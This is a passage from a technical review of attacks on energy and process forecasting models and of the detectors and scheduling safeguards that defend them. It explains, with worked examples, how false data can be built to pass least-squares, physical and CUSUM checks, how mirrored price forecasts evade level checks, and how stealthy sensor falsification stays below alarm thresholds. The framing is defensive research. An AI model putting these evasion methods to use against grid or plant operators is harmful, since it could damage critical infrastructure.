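### Physical consistency

Some checks use known relationships between variables instead of patterns learned from data alone. For a wind farm, the operator can compare the measured output P with the output g(v) that the turbines' power curve gives for the measured wind speed v:

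score = |P − g(v)| ÷ usual size of this difference.

If the curve gives 25 MW, the usual difference is 3 MW and the farm reports 40 MW, the score is 5. This check is likely to catch an attacker who falsifies only the wind speed or only the output. The check doesn't work for tomorrow's wind forecast, because there is no output to compare it with yet. The operator can instead compare the forecast with one from another weather service, or check whether the forecasts for neighbouring sites are consistent.

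*Physics-aware learning for detecting robust universal perturbation attacks in wind power forecasting* (Wang, Qian and Ruan, 2026) uses physics to detect universal perturbations, which are fixed changes that spoil the forecasts for many different inputs. An attacker can prepare such a change in advance. But because it doesn't adapt to the day's weather, it should often break the relationships between variables, so a physical check has a good chance of finding it.

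An attacker who knows the relationships between inputs can manipulate the data without violating them. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), simply applying FGSM to power systems is ineffective because the attack must also obey physical laws. Attackers can instead start with false data that already pass the physical check, then add a perturbation that also deceives the AI detector.

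*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) simulates attackers who recalculate all the false measurements with a simplified model of the grid. Checking for deviations from that same model can't flag these measurements, but a check based on the full equations could, unless the attackers used those equations too.

### False wind data that pass a common check

*Robustness of Short-Term Wind Power Forecasting against False Data Injection Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and Wang, 2020) shows how false data can pass a check based on least squares. This common check fits a relationship to the data and flags records that lie far from it.

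Suppose the relationship is a straight line between wind speed and output, and all three records are under the attacker's control.

| Wind speed (m/s) | True output (MW) | Distance from fitted line | False output (MW) | Distance from new fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | +0.67 | 21 | +0.67 |
| 6 | 19 | −1.33 | 31 | −1.33 |
| 7 | 31 | +0.67 | 45 | +0.67 |

The attacker added twice the wind speed to each output. This increased the slope of the fitted line by exactly two, so the outputs' distances from the line stayed the same and the check didn't detect the change. In general, an attacker can add any linear combination of the input columns used in the fit to the outputs without changing these distances.

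Zhang and colleagues poisoned six wind forecasting models by putting such false data into the history used to train them. Falsifying all of an 18-month history raised the average error of the three models that forecast a single value by 25%, and falsifying all of a six-month history raised it by 45%. Falsifying a fifth of the 18-month history raised it by only 1.5%. The researchers picked the false values at random from those that pass the check, so an attacker who chose them carefully could probably do more harm.

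The same arithmetic applies to live inputs if a detector refits its line to the data it is checking. A detector using a line fitted to older, trusted data would easily catch the attack in the example, since the false outputs are 10 to 14 MW too high. Like the aircraft engine monitor, the detector needs a reference the attacker can't change.

### Why most alarms can be false

A price or load model that runs every hour receives 8,760 sets of inputs a year. Suppose an attacker manipulates 24 of them, and the detector catches 90% of manipulated inputs and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones.

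| | Manipulated | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 24 | 8,736 |
| Alarms | about 22 | about 87 |
| No alarm | about 2 | about 8,649 |

Only about one alarm in five is true, even though the detector is right about 99% of the time. If attackers manipulate a share s of the inputs, the detector catches a share d of those, and it flags a share a of clean inputs, then the share of alarms that are true is

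s × d ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × a).

For half of the alarms in this example to be correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.25% without missing more attacks.

Published F1 scores don't show this problem because researchers usually test detectors on data with many attacks. The detector in the example would have an F1 score of 94% if half of the inputs were manipulated, but its score is 32% with 24 manipulated inputs in 8,760. In two of the three patterns in the Brazilian study, the attacker altered about half of the readings. The support vector machine did best there with ν = 0.1, the lowest value tested. If a tenth of clean windows fell outside its boundary in normal operation, it would raise about 3,500 false alarms a year.

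More recent detectors have the same difficulty. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for household and regional demand data fed to large pretrained forecasting models. Six small models each examine one group of features, and a seventh combines their results to accept or reject the input. The best version caught 96.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean inputs. In the hourly example, that would mean 23 true alarms and 192 false ones. The detector still did far better than the anomaly detection built into TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting model, whose F1 score never exceeded 0.32 on the same tests.

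Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. With 87 false and 22 true alarms, an automatic response is worthwhile if it prevents more than about four times as much damage after a true alarm as it causes after a false one. If a person has to investigate each alarm, they will deal with a false one roughly every four days, which is manageable for a large grid operator but perhaps not for a small factory.

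A second, independent check can remove most false alarms. If the operator compares each flagged temperature with data from another weather service, and this clears 90% of false alarms, about 9 remain. A manipulated input that passes can still be detected later through its effect on the forecast or the schedule.

### Unusual weather and changing consumption

False alarms come in clusters because detectors flag unusual data, and the weather can be unusual for days. During a record heatwave, correct temperature readings may be higher than anything in the detector's history. If the system replaces them with typical values, the load forecast will be too low just when demand is highest, which can lead to load shedding.

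Checking a wind farm's data against its power curve can cause false alarms. *UniWind* (2026), which presents a day-ahead forecasting model, notes that wind farm records often contain shutdowns and curtailment, when a farm deliberately produces less than it could. A farm that is shut down in a strong wind fails the check even though its data are correct. A detector can avoid this false alarm if it also receives the turbines' operating status, as long as the attacker can't falsify that too.

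Consumption also changes permanently. When many households install heat pumps, winter load rises, and a detector trained on earlier winters will keep raising false alarms. Retraining it on recent data fixes this but lets an attacker gradually shift what the detector treats as normal, as in the aircraft engine study.

### What to do after an alarm

An operator can ignore an alarm, tell the forecasting model about it or replace the suspicious data. Turowski, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Managing Anomalies in Energy Time Series for Automated Forecasting*, compared these options at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology:

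- The raw strategy leaves the data as they are.
- The detection strategy marks suspicious values and gives the marks to the forecasting model as extra inputs.
- The compensation strategy replaces suspicious values with estimates from a model of the trend, the usual daily and seasonal patterns, and holidays.

One study used four years of one customer's electricity consumption and forecast the next 24 hours with eight methods, ranging from copying yesterday's values to neural networks. One test inserted metering faults, such as a run of zeros followed by a spike, and the other inserted periods of unusually low or high consumption lasting 12 to 36 hours.

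Compensation gave the lowest RMSE for four of the eight forecasting methods when the data contained metering faults, and for seven when it contained unusual consumption. Linear regression was most accurate on data with faults when the data was left unchanged, and a simple neural network was most accurate with the detection strategy in both tests. No strategy was as accurate as forecasting from clean data. Turowski and colleagues recommend compensation as a default because it was often a close second when it wasn't best.

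Their results probably overstate the benefit of compensation a little. The detector and the replacement model both used the entire series, including values recorded after the forecast, which a real operator wouldn't have. The researchers also compared all forecasts with the original series, as if the unusual consumption had never happened. That comparison is right for falsified data, but if consumption really has changed, replacing it with typical values makes the forecast worse. None of the inserted anomalies was an attack designed to mislead the model.

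Shi and colleagues repair flagged data instead of replacing them. Their method splits the flagged window into a slow trend and four bands of faster variation. It then finds the most similar clean window in the same customer's history and shrinks the faster variations to bring the flagged window as close as possible to it. If even the most similar window is too different, the method skips the repair and forecasts by carrying recent values forward.

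The table shows how the repair depends on the available history. A repair counts as harmful if it raises the forecast error by more than 1%.

| Past data used as reference | Flagged windows repaired | Reduction in input error | Harmful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same customer, same season | 94.2% | 61.8% | 2.1% |
| Other customers | 78.4% | 45.6% | 6.8% |
| Same customer, different season | 72.6% | 42.8% | 8.4% |
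| Same customer, during rare events | 55.1% | 29.4% | 9.7% |

Repair therefore works worst during rare events, when false alarms are also most likely. Skipping doubtful repairs cut the share of harmful repairs in the same-season test from 5.4% to 2.1%.

Repairing manipulated inputs helps some forecasting models more than others. On one dataset, the repair removed 35% of the input error caused by an attack. This brought the forecasts of one pretrained model, TimeLLM, 50% closer to what they would have been with clean data, but those of another, TimesFM, only 10% closer.

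An operator can also avoid alarms by cleaning every input. *Dimensionally constrained adversarial attack and defense in wind power forecasting* (Min, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) passes all data through a denoising autoencoder, which learns to turn disturbed inputs back into clean ones. This requires no threshold, but the autoencoder also processes the 8,736 clean inputs in the hourly example. Min and colleagues report that it preserved accuracy on clean data and protected forecasts better than adversarial training did, but Tusher and colleagues' turbine study found the opposite on both points.

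## Checking forecasts and decisions against historical patterns

Some manipulated inputs pass every input check but still lead to an odd forecast or schedule. An operator can catch some of these by comparing the forecast and the resulting decision with what happened under similar conditions in the past.

| Check | What it can catch | When the alarm comes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast against similar past days | Unusual price levels or daily shapes | Before scheduling |
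| Forecast against a simpler model with different data | Large changes caused by inputs that only the main model uses | Before scheduling |
| Forecast against measurements | Any large error, whatever its cause | An hour or so later for load, after the auction for day-ahead prices |
| Schedule against past schedules | Production in unusual hours | Before production starts |
| Expected against realised savings | Any manipulation that costs money | Between a day and many months later |

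These checks have been proposed for price forecasts and production schedules, but nobody appears to have tested them under attack in those uses. Kortmann and Cramer, for example, leave automated detection to future work. The published tests cover household load and the sensors of a simulated chemical plant.

### The level and the shape of a price forecast

The simplest check compares the day's average forecast price with the average on similar past days. Suppose those days had an average of €70 with a standard deviation of €15, and the operator flags any forecast more than 2.6 standard deviations away. In the four-hour example, the forecast that is €50 too high averages €120, which is 3.3 standard deviations above the past average, so the check flags it even though it is harmless. The mirrored forecast costs the plant €80, but it passes the check because it averages exactly €70.

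No threshold can fix this, because mirroring never changes the average. It replaces each price p(t) with 2μ − p(t), where μ is the average price, so the new average is 2μ − μ = μ.

A check on the daily shape ignores the average. The operator subtracts each profile's own average and computes the correlation

r = Σ a(t) · b(t) ÷ √(Σ a(t)² · Σ b(t)²),

where a(t) is what remains of the forecast and b(t) what remains of the typical profile for similar days. The result is 1 if the two shapes match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the table, the typical profile is 40, 60, 80 and 100 €/MWh, the same as the day's true prices.

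| Forecast | Prices (€/MWh) | Level score | Correlation | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 0 | 1 | €0 |
| 50 too high | 90, 110, 130, 150 | 3.3 | 1 | €0 |
| Mirrored | 100, 80, 60, 40 | 0 | −1 | €80 |
| Middle hours swapped | 40, 71, 69, 100 | 0 | 0.94 | €20 |

The shape check detects the mirrored forecast but would probably miss the swapped hours, because genuine days often differ from the typical profile by more than the forecast with swapped hours does.

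The check also depends on prices following a regular daily pattern. In summer, solar power lowers prices around noon fairly predictably. In winter, prices depend more on wind, which can pick up at any hour, so the operator has to accept lower correlations. The check is therefore probably weakest in winter, when the mirror attack does the most damage.

An operator who selects similar days by their load, wind and solar forecasts gets closer matches, but an attacker may have falsified those forecasts. If the false data show a calm morning and a windy evening, the system picks past days with low evening prices, so a mirrored price forecast looks normal. Selecting days by date and weekday gives looser matches, but the attacker cannot influence the selection.

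### A simpler model with different data

The operator can also run a second model that uses none of the vulnerable inputs. For day-ahead prices, this could be a linear model that uses only the calendar and the prices the exchange has already published.

Suppose the simple model forecasts 50, 65, 75 and 90 €/MWh. On average, its forecast differs from the correct one by €7.50 and from the mirrored one by €32.50, so a threshold of €20 separates them. It differs from the forecast with the swapped hours by €8, hardly more than on an ordinary day.

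Using different data for the two models matters more than using different designs. In the Swiss load experiments, perturbations computed on a substitute model also worked on the real one. Two models that receive the same false temperature may make similar errors, and their agreement would then wrongly reassure the operator.

A model without weather data can't predict a storm. It will disagree with the main model on many of the days when the main model is most useful, so the operator shouldn't automatically switch to it whenever the two disagree.

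### Comparing forecasts with measurements

A grid operator can compare a load forecast with metered demand after about an hour. By then it has already committed its slow power stations, but it may still have time to start faster ones for the evening. A factory has to wait for the auction results, which come too late to change its plan.

Single forecast errors vary a lot, so operators often add them up. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector keeps a running total, as Cai and colleagues' detector for camera images does. Each hour, CUSUM adds the actual value minus the forecast, less an allowance for ordinary errors. With an allowance of 50 kWh and an alarm threshold of 150 kWh, an attack that adds 150 kWh to every hour's load raises the total by about 100 kWh an hour and sets off the alarm in the second hour. An attack that adds less than 50 kWh could continue undetected for a long time.

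### Attacks on household demand response

Hatalis, Venkitasubramaniam and Kishore (2019), in *Modeling and Detection of Future Cyber-Enabled DSM Data Attacks using Supervised Learning*, tested CUSUM and six other detectors on simulated household demand response. They simulated 200 homes by recombining whole days of consumption from seven real homes. Part of each home's load responds automatically to an hourly price, and doubling the price halves that part. The grid operator sets the price to bring the total load towards 200 kWh an hour. The average load was 332 kWh when none of the load responded, 269 kWh when half of each home's load did, and 208 kWh when 99% did.

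The simulated attacker raises the load of hacked homes. Hatalis and colleagues prove that sending those homes false prices can have the same effect if part of their load responds to price. This attack can be detected in the same way as a bad forecast, by comparing expected and actual load, although it does not target a forecasting model's inputs.

Each test had 24 clean hours followed by 24 hours with one of three attacks:

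- A ramp attack adds 5 kWh more each hour.
- A sudden attack adds 150 kWh to every hour.
- A point attack adds between 100 and 300 kWh in five separate hours.

CUSUM and the generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT) both work on the errors of a statistical load forecast. GLRT looks for a shift in the average error over a window. The other five detectors are classifiers trained on clean data and simulated attacks, and they examine the last 24 hours of load. The table gives the share of hours each detector classified correctly, first with 10% of the load responding to price and then with 90%.

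| Detector | Ramp | Sudden | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6% → 87.5% | 100% → 100% | 87.5% → 75.0% |
| Random forest | 77.1% → 77.1% | 97.9% → 93.8% | 64.6% → 60.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 70.8% → 79.2% | 77.1% → 100% | 75.0% → 72.9% |
| Gradient boosting | 85.4% → 85.4% | 97.9% → 100% | 66.7% → 64.6% |
| Neural network | 56.3% → 75.0% | 95.8% → 79.2% | 20.8% → 14.6% |
| GLRT | 79.2% → 91.7% | 95.8% → 97.9% | 58.3% → 58.3% |
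| CUSUM | 83.3% → 87.5% | 95.8% → 100% | 95.8% → 100% |

Hatalis and colleagues conclude that greater participation can make attacks worse but also easier to detect, because the attacks' effects add up across more of the load. The table only partly supports the detection claim. The seven detectors' average accuracy rose from 77% to 83% for ramp attacks and from 94% to 96% for sudden ones, but fell from 67% to 64% for point attacks. Each test covers only 48 hours, so one hour changes the result by two percentage points.

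A follow-up paper, *Modeling and Detection of Future Cyber-Enabled DSM Data Attacks* (Hatalis, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), links greater participation to worse but more detectable attacks only for the ramp and sudden types. It also reports that detectors that assume no particular error distribution did better for small groups of users.

Both papers describe point attacks as the hardest to detect. In the 2019 tests, accuracy makes detection look better than it was, because only five of the 48 hours were attacked and a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 90% of the time. With 10% of the load responding, logistic regression found four of the five attacked hours but also flagged five clean ones. The neural network found three attacked hours and flagged 36 clean ones.

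CUSUM was the exception, finding all five attacked hours at both levels of participation, with two false alarms at the lower level and none at the higher. This is probably because it resets to zero after each alarm, whereas in detectors that use a longer window, one spike affects the result for hours after the load returns to normal.

These results are optimistic because Hatalis and colleagues used the same data to choose each detector's threshold and to test the detector, and because the attacks were very large compared with a normal load of about 330 kWh. They point out that an attacker who knows the grid well could use a weaker attack. A book chapter by Griffith and Golmie considers such an attacker, who varies the volume of false data to avoid detection.

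### Predicting each sensor from the others

In a process plant, the sensors can provide a check on each other. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a model to predict each critical sensor's reading from other readings taken at the same moment. The detector raises an alarm if the residual,

|reading − prediction|,

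exceeds a threshold. Like a check of load against a forecast, it compares a reported value with an expected one, but here the reported value is the suspicious one.

They tested it on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 control settings. False readings matter because the plant's controllers act on them directly. In one simulated attack, the reactor's pressure passed the safety limit of 3,000 kPa after two hours, which could cause an explosion.

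The detectors covered five critical sensors: the pressure, temperature and liquid level in the reactor, and the liquid levels in the separator and the product stripper. Each prediction used 36 other sensors and nine control signals. The training data came from 72-hour simulations with 20 different starting conditions.

The simulated attacker knows the plant and the detectors, can falsify a limited number of sensors, and tries to shift one critical reading as far as possible without triggering an alarm. Suppose an alarm goes off when the pressure reading differs from its predicted value by more than 2 units. The two are currently equal, and the prediction rises by 0.8 for each unit increase in another sensor's reading. An attacker who controls only the pressure reading can raise it by 2 units. If the attacker can also raise the other sensor's reading by 5, the prediction rises by 4, and the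 pressure reading can rise by 6.

Neural networks predicted the readings more accurately than linear regression but tended to let the attacker falsify readings by more, often much more, without being detected. Averaging the two kinds of model didn't solve the problem. As the example suggests, a more accurate model allows a tighter threshold, but this doesn't help if its predictions respond strongly to false readings. The networks were small and dated from 2018, with two to four hidden layers of 10 to 20 units, so the comparison may not hold for newer models.

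Ghafouri and colleagues then chose the thresholds on the assumption that the attacker would respond to them:

1. Start with thresholds that produce an acceptable number of false alarms.
2. Compute the most harmful undetected attack on each critical sensor.
3. Lower the threshold for the sensor where the attack does the most harm.
4. Raise the threshold where the attack does the least harm, until the total number of false alarms is back to its original level.
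5. Repeat until the greatest harm stops falling.

With linear detectors, the procedure began by lowering the alarm threshold for the stripper level, the most vulnerable reading, and raising it for reactor temperature, the least vulnerable. The final thresholds significantly reduced the impact of the worst undetected attack without raising the total number of false alarms. However, the procedure started from a target of one false alarm an hour, or 24 a day, which many control room operators would find too many. A lower target would require higher thresholds, which would allow larger attacks to go undetected.

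An operator could apply the same principle to price forecasts by setting the strictest checks for the hours between which the plant can move production and tolerating larger deviations in other hours.

### How quickly evidence builds up

Ye and Tang (2025), in *Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems*, study the attacker's trade-off between disrupting a process and staying hidden. They measure both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is the average evidence that one observation gives for an attack when an attack is under way. The attacker minimises

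−D(process under attack ‖ normal process) + λ × D(readings under attack ‖ normal readings),

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about detection. The assumed detector is the likelihood ratio test, which misses the fewest attacks for a given rate of false alarms. Real detectors can only do as well or worse.

For a single reading that follows a bell curve, an attack that multiplies its variance by v gives

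D = ½ × (v − 1 − ln v).

An attack that increases the standard deviation by 10% gives 0.0097 of evidence per reading, and one that doubles it gives 0.81. If the readings are independent, the evidence adds up, and a total of about 4.6 is enough for a false-alarm risk of roughly 1%. Reaching that total takes about 475 readings for the weaker attack and six for the stronger one. A sensor that reports every second produces 475 readings in eight minutes, but a price forecast made once a day takes almost 16 months.

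Ye and Tang also show that if the attacker gives enough weight to staying hidden, the best attack adds fluctuations that average zero. A check on averages would miss these fluctuations, as it would miss a mirrored price profile.

Their practical contribution for defenders is a measure of each sensor's vulnerability, based on how much disruption an attacker can cause through it and how easily that disruption could be detected. They illustrate it on a simulated process with two reactors. An operator could use it to decide which sensors to duplicate or which connections to secure first. The theory assumes that the process stays close to steady operation, that disturbances follow a bell curve and that the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Electricity prices don't fit those assumptions well because they spike suddenly.

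Other work on process control tries to rely less on passive checks. *Enhancing Cybersecurity of Chemical Process Control Systems* (Durand) describes two passive policies that compare readings with estimated or predicted states, and an active policy that probes the process to see whether the readings respond as they should. Their benefits depend on the type of attack. A factory can't probe a price forecast this way, because its own actions hardly affect the market. *RESPONSE* (Liu, Sajid and colleagues, 2025) proposes a control framework that aims to keep a plant stable even if detection is unreliable.

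### Comparing schedules and savings with the past

Checking the schedule can catch manipulation that the forecast checks missed, including interference with the scheduling program. In the four-hour example, the usual schedule is 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 MWh. The mirrored forecast reverses this schedule, moving 2 MWh into the expensive hours.

Comparing what the new and usual schedules would cost at typical prices for similar days is a better check than counting the megawatt-hours moved. The mirrored forecast's schedule would cost €80 more than the usual one, the schedule with the swapped hours €20 more, and a harmless move between two similar hours about €1 more. Counting megawatt-hours would cause many false alarms, because when two hours have almost the same price, a difference of €1 can move a whole megawatt-hour from one to the other in the cheapest schedule.

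This check, too, gives a false alarm when prices really do follow an unusual pattern. It could also miss an attack designed to imitate past behaviour.

The last check compares the schedule's expected savings with the plant's actual savings. With the mirrored forecast, the schedule is expected to save €40 compared with steady operation, but the plant loses €40 instead. The operator learns this only after the auction, but the check covers all and only the manipulations that cost money.

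Realised savings usually fall short of the plan even without an attack. The scheduling program picks the hours that look cheapest, and some of them look cheap only because the forecast is too low. The operator therefore has to compare the shortfall with its normal size.

Small attacks can take a long time to detect. Suppose the hydrogen plant's daily shortfall normally varies with a standard deviation of €10,000, an invented figure. The mirror attack at ε = 0.5 cost this plant about €26,000 a day, or 2.6 standard deviations, which would often raise an alarm within a day or two. At ε = 0.1, it cost about €1,400 a day. Averaging over more days reduces the noise, but the average shortfall would still take about a year to stand out as clearly. A persistent shortfall also doesn't prove there was an attack, because an outdated price model produces one too.

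### Limiting the decision itself

An operator can limit the damage without detecting anything by capping how far the schedule departs from steady operation. Let θ be the share of the full departure that the operator allows. In the four-hour example, the plant pays

280 − 40θ euros with the correct forecast and 280 + 40θ euros with the mirrored one.

A schedule halfway between steady and flexible operation costs €260 with correct prices and €300 with mirrored ones, so it halves both the gain and the loss.

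If attacks occur on a share s of days, the average saving is 40θ × (1 − 2s). Full flexibility saves the most on average when attacks occur on fewer than half of days, and steady operation is best when they occur on more than half. The halfway schedule never has the highest average saving, but it may suit an operator who can't tolerate a very bad day.

The same formula applies after an alarm. If only one alarm in five is correct, as in the hourly example for input detectors, following the forecast still saves €24 on average, while switching to steady operation saves nothing. An operator should therefore try to verify an alarm before giving up the schedule.

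Kortmann and Cramer's results support the same conclusion. Under the strongest mirror attack, the aluminium plant lost the most compared with steady operation. Even for that plant, steady operation would be cheaper only if such attacks occurred in more than about 76% of months.

A cap on hourly power reduces the savings by less than its size suggests. If the plant in the four-hour example can use at most 1.17 MWh an hour instead of 1.5, its extra capacity falls by two thirds, but it can still avoid the €100 hour. It then pays €260 and keeps half of its savings. With the mirrored forecast, it pays €300.

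Kortmann and Cramer came closest to testing such a cap when they compared plants with different amounts of spare capacity. The plant with 5% spare capacity saved almost 40% as much as the plant with 50%. Up to ε = 0.25, the mirror attack removed about the same share of both plants' savings, so a cap would mainly reduce the amount of money at stake.

Robust scheduling uses a set of possible prices instead of a single forecast, and picks the schedule whose highest cost across the set is lowest. The protection depends on which prices are in the set. If every hour's price could be up to €20 higher than forecast, the worst case adds €20 to every hour, so a plant with fixed total electricity use gets the same schedule as before and no protection.

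If the set contains a forecast and its mirror image, robust scheduling removes all the savings. In the four-hour example, the two prices for each hour add up to €140, so the two costs of any 4 MWh schedule add up to €560. The higher of the two is therefore at least €280, which is what steady operation costs.

A more useful set contains the forecast and the typical profile for similar days. When the two agree, the plant uses its full flexibility and pays €240. When the forecast is mirrored and the typical profile is right, the plant runs steadily and pays €280 instead of €320. But when prices really are reversed and the forecast is correct, the plant still pays €280, €40 more than if it had trusted the forecast. In this example, the rule saves money overall only if mirrored forecasts are more common than days with reversed prices.

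## Testing defences against an attacker who knows them

Suppose a grid operator flags any temperature forecast that changes by more than 2.6°C between updates. A developer tests this check by adding 4°C to otherwise unchanged forecasts, and it flags all of them. An attacker who knows the threshold can add 2.5°C to the same forecasts without being flagged. If the error in the load forecast is proportional to the temperature added, the attacker still causes more than 60% of the error that adding 4°C would have caused. The check is useful because it limits the error, but the test overstated how much protection it gives.

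An attacker who takes the defence into account is called adaptive. Few of the studies described so far tested one, but Ghafouri and colleagues did so for the sensors of a chemical plant. Arunkumar and colleagues also tested one, and found that a patient attacker could largely defeat an engine monitor that had stopped nearly all simpler attacks.

### What a sound test needs

A test that an operator can rely on has five ingredients:

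- It states the attack budget in physical units, such as 1°C or 0.5 m/s, so that the operator can compare it with what an attacker could plausibly change. It also tries larger budgets, to show how quickly the protection fades.
- Its attacks are stronger than those used in training. They take more steps, start from several points, push the forecast both up and down, and target the defended model, not the original one.
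- Its attacker knows about every check and tries to pass it.
- It lets the attacker change only the data that a real attacker could reach, and only at times when that would be possible.
- It measures what the defence costs when nobody attacks, and what an attack costs in euros or lost load as well as in forecast error.

The third requirement adds one condition to the attacker's optimisation problem. If s is the detector's score and τ its alarm threshold, the attacker now looks for

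maximum of L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ within the budget for which s(x + δ) ≤ τ.

A detector that catches most random attacks may hardly lower this maximum.

Some results show that the attack used in a test was too weak. A larger attack budget (ε) should never reduce the damage, because the attacker can always use less of it. In the Brazilian solar study, however, doubling ε from 0.05 to 0.10 lowered the damage to one of the undefended models. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should also do at least as well as one without it. When a test breaks either rule, a stronger attack was possible, so a good result is weak evidence that the defence works.

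### One false value for each hour

Forecasting also limits the attacker in a way image recognition doesn't, because input windows overlap. A false load reported for 3 pm has to stay the same in every later window that includes 3 pm.

Suppose a model forecasts the next hour's load as

2 × latest load − load one hour earlier,

and the attacker can change each value by up to 0.1. If each window could have its own false data, the attacker would raise the latest value and lower the earlier one, which lifts every forecast by 0.3. But an hour later the value that the attacker raised has become the earlier one, and the attack would need it to be low.

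If the attacker can enter only one false value per hour, the best way to keep the forecast high is to raise every value by 0.1. This raises the forecast by 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, a third as much. An attacker who doesn't care about the direction can still shift the forecast by 0.3 each time by raising and lowering the load in alternate hours. The constraint therefore weakens a steady attack far more than an alternating one, which a detector is more likely to notice.

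Su and colleagues measured the effect on four recent forecasting models and three datasets, including one on electricity consumption. Each window held 96 values, and the attacker could change each value by up to 10%. They made eight older attacks consistent by picking one of the contradictory false values at random. The strongest raised the mean squared error by only 3 to 8%, averaged over the four models. An attack designed to be consistent raised it by 9.5 to 25.7%, and by 56% for one model on the electricity data. Testing a model only with adapted older attacks can therefore make it look two or three times as robust as it is.

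Even the stronger attack raised the typical error (RMSE) by only about 5 to 12% on average, which is small compared with the damage in many earlier studies, although their budgets and models were different. The attack also has an advantage that no live attacker would have, because it chooses each false value using all the windows that will contain it, including future measurements.

The constraint applies mainly to measured values, such as past load. Weather services reissue their forecasts several times a day, so a new false temperature for tomorrow afternoon looks like an ordinary revision. A day-ahead price model receives new load, wind and solar forecasts for each day. The constraint therefore matters less for the results on manipulated weather and price inputs than for those on past load.

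### Attacks in real time

In *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*, Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil add two more restrictions. Their attacker doesn't know the future and can change only the newest measurement, because earlier ones are already recorded. They tested such attacks on forecasts of the capacity that mobile phone networks need. As with load forecasts, too little capacity does more harm than too much.

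The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can see its forecasts, and uses a second model to predict future traffic. When those predictions were accurate, changes equal to 10% of peak traffic raised the average cost of the forecasts from 0.13 to 0.31, an increase to almost 2.4 times the original. This measure weights shortfalls and excess capacity differently, so it is closer to a decision cost than RMSE is.

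The attack became weaker as the attacker's own predictions got worse. If the same is true in energy, regular load should be easier to attack in real time than volatile prices, because it is easier to predict.

A live attacker can also choose when to act. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who manipulates fewer than 10% of time steps in forecasts of household electricity use. When the attacker chose which steps to attack, the error at those steps was up to 2.42 times as high as in a similar attack without that choice.

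That figure probably overstates the benefit of good timing. The attacker acts when the model's prediction interval, the range likely to contain the true value, is unusually wide. A wide interval normally indicates low confidence, although the paper describes these as moments of high confidence. Many of them were demand peaks, when the error is probably high anyway, and the results don't include the error without an attack at those steps.

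The results for detection are more worrying. In one setting, an attacker who chose when to perturb the inputs cut a detector's F1 score from 0.369 to 0.165, even without designing the perturbations to evade it. An attacker who did design them for that purpose might lower the score further.

### Adversarial training inside a detector

Many anomaly detectors contain a forecasting model, so inputs that mislead the model can also make the detector miss anomalies. *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training* (Madabhushi and Dewri, 2025) studies such a detector for household electricity. A network predicts each minute's consumption from the previous 60 minutes. The detector divides the prediction error by the average past error and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

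The simulated attacker takes control of appliances such as water heaters and car chargers and switches them on. The meters correctly record the extra load, which then enters the forecasting network's inputs. In one test, the attack added 12 kW from 3 to 6 am. The simplest network's forecasts soon rose to match the higher load, so the prediction error shrank and the detector missed the attack. Forecasts raised by an attack can also cause false alarms after it ends, because they are too high for normal consumption.

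Madabhushi and Dewri therefore trained the networks not to follow sudden jumps. In 5% of the training records, they changed the last of the 60 values by 4 to 13 kW, about as much as large appliances use, and left the correct answer unchanged. They used FGSM, BIM or PGD to choose the direction of change that should reduce the error, whereas ordinary adversarial training uses the direction that increases it.

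The table shows averages across 2,000 scenarios, in which the attacker added 1 to 100 kW during 5% to 100% of the minutes. A constant attack adds the full amount at once, while a gradual one builds up to it. The false alarm figures are for constant attacks.

| Network | Training | Constant attacks detected | False alarms | Gradual attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Ordinary | 55% | 48% | 52% |
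| Feed-forward | FGSM | 99% | 5% | 80% |
| Feed-forward | PGD | 99% | 5% | 81% |
| LSTM | Ordinary | 51% | 44% | 52% |
| LSTM | FGSM | 95% | 12% | 86% |
| LSTM | BIM | 45% | 19% | 44% |
| LSTM | PGD | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| CNN-LSTM | Ordinary | 96% | 6% | 80% |
| CNN-LSTM | FGSM | 96% | 5% | 81% |
| CNN-LSTM | PGD | 96% | 5% | 81% |

The simplest network improved the most, because its forecasts had followed the attacks most closely. Its forecasts rose as high as 50 kW before the training and stayed below 5 kW after it. The CNN-LSTM, which combines a convolutional and a recurrent network, had never followed attacks far and hardly changed. The LSTM improved greatly with FGSM but detected fewer attacks with BIM, which is usually the stronger method. The pattern was much the same on two more datasets, from Mexico and Norway.

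Changing the last value at random worked about as well as the gradient methods for the simplest network, but it made the CNN-LSTM worse. It worked less well for the LSTM, which then missed even an extra 100 kW when the attack covered about 80% of minutes.

The averages make all the detectors look better than they are, because four fifths of the scenarios add more than 20 kW to a single home, and a fixed limit on plausible consumption would catch many of those. Smaller attacks that cover most of the day are harder to detect. For attacks below 20 kW in more than 70% of minutes, the simplest network's detection rate rose from 28% to about 89%, while the CNN-LSTM's rose only from 61% to between 63 and 66%. When attacks covered most of the day, gradual ones were also much harder to detect than constant ones of the same size, with detection rates 18 to 33 percentage points lower in four cases that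 Madabhushi and Dewri examined.

The false-alarm rates are probably too low as well. For two of the networks, the threshold is the 80th percentile of scores on the validation data. If those data contain no attacks, a fifth of ordinary minutes would raise an alarm, which is 288 alarms a day. The table's rates are lower, probably because attacks raise the average past error that the detector divides by. The retrained networks also tend to underpredict, so a family that plugs in a new electric car could set off more alarms.

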